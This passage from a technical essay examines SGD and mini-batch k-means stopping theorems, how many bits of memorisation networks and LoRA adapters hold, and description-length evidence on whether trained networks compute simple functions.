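The conflict arises whenever an epoch has fewer than about 256/β steps, or 2,560 steps for β = 0.1. With the smallest permitted batches, that covers datasets of up to about 10 billion examples. In longer epochs, the complexity limit, which grows with n, allows batch-specific gains, and ruling those out requires the reversibility argument.

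By the same calculation, the proof's first case, in which the model's accuracies on seen and unseen data differ by β/4, almost never occurs under the simplicity assumption. Such a difference would save 3,906 bits, twice as many as the description of the accuracy function may use. Lossy compression doesn't change this. Schwartzman allows an approximate accuracy function that is within about β/100 on both sets, but any function that separates seen from unseen data that well takes at least about 3,300 bits to describe.

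### The contrast with mini-batch k-means

Schwartzman's k-means theorem (ICLR 2023) avoids these problems because its batches are large enough for progress on a batch to carry over to the full dataset, as it does for the tiny classifiers above.

The SGD theorem assumes that batch progress continues, whereas the k-means algorithm measures it and stops when it fades. Every run therefore either makes progress or ends, so the k-means result needs no assumption about the run that could be impossible to satisfy. The bound on the number of iterations does not imply that the final clustering is a local minimum, but Schwartzman also bounds its loss. If the starting centres are chosen with the standard k-means++ scheme, the final loss is on average within a factor of the lowest possible loss that grows only logarithmically with the number of centres. The full-batch algorithm has the same guarantee.

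A similar theorem for classifiers follows from the counting argument. SGD draws a new shuffle each epoch, so the decoder can use the parameters from the start of the epoch as well as the dataset. The relevant complexity is then the number of bits k needed to describe the accuracy function given both. Knowledge from earlier epochs does not add to k, so the model can be large and complicated.

With batches of about 8k/β² examples, accuracy on a batch stays within β/4 of accuracy on the dataset, up to bookkeeping terms. A run that stops once its average batch gain drops to β then lasts at most 2/β steps, which is 20 steps for β = 0.1. This version doesn't require smoothness, reversible arithmetic or a particular starting distribution. Unlike the k-means theorem, it doesn't guarantee how good the final model is. Its other drawback is the batch size, which for β = 0.1 is 800 examples for every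 bit the model can pick up within an epoch.

### How many bits trained networks hold

Measurements of memory capacity give an idea of k. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter in the literature. The lower figure comes from synthetic facts, and the upper end reflects the roughly 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured on random data. If only these usable bits count, the limit of 1,953 bits corresponds to 490 to 980 parameters instead of 61.

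The most direct evidence on what a model can learn from a given starting point comes from LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random tokens, as Morris and colleagues had done with whole models. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trainable.

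One adapter, which modifies every linear layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, has 550,000 parameters. After 64,000 steps it stored 2.53 bits per parameter, and this was still growing by 6–8% with each doubling of training time. That is about 1.4 million bits in total, for which the stopping theorem would require batches of 1.1 billion examples. Measured storage is only a proxy for k, since a better training method might store more.

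Ordinary training may use much less than the capacity. Tan and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the correct answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own attempts. At the same accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as GRPO did. How much a model learns about a specific batch therefore depends on the training objective as well as the number of parameters.

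Small networks also tend to learn a rule before they memorise. In the modular arithmetic experiments of *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, models with room to store the whole training set still generalised at once, because finding the rule was faster than memorising for models of that size. On some tasks, the smallest models that succeeded had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to memorise the labels.

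The theorem requires a stricter form of simplicity than that. For arithmetic modulo 113, memorising the labels of the 6,328 training examples would take about 43,000 bits. With β = 0.1, the simplicity assumption would limit the accuracy function to about a hundredth of a bit.

### Evidence that trained networks are simple

Several lines of work find that networks favour simple functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses experiments by Mingard and co-authors, in which the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function falls off exponentially with the function's description length. They estimated that length with a Lempel-Ziv compressor, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. *Solomonoff induction* notes that any predictor favours simplicity under some measure of description length, so this preference is not special in itself. The experiments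 also concern random weights. If training started from random weights and its steps were one-to-one, the trained network would keep this simplicity but would have learned nothing.

Measuring the complexity of a particular trained network is difficult. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that the classical theory of description length assumes that different parameters give different models, which is false for neural networks, and extends the theory to cover them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives an upper bound, measurable during training, on the description length of the trained parameters relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm produces. The bound is the regret, which is the total code length of the labels when each is encoded with a model trained on the earlier ones, minus their code length under the final model.

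This bound would usually be too loose for the theorem. A model that guesses on yes-or-no labels for its first 5,000 examples has a regret of about 5,000 bits if it ends up fitting those labels, which is already above the 1,953 bits allowed for a billion examples. A regret that high cannot show that the model is simple enough, though the model may still be.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at fixed precision. The smallest weight norm such a transformer needs to compute a function f, suitably normalised, approaches K(f)/log₂K(f) as the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) grows. Each non-zero weight contributes about log₂K(f) bits, mostly through its position in the network.

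Half of this result holds for every such network. If the normalised norm is N, a program of about N log₂N bits, plus a term proportional to N, can simulate the network. Strong weight decay can therefore guarantee some degree of simplicity. Ignoring the term proportional to N, a network could have up to about 245 non-zero weights of the smallest possible size within the 1,953-bit limit, and including the term lowers that number.

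The other half, which would make weight decay select the simplest function that fits the data, holds only at global optima of the regularised loss. Musat doubts that the full distribution of networks under common priors, such as Gaussian weights, favours simple functions in the same way. Using this half to support the simplicity assumption would first require a proof that SGD reaches a global optimum.
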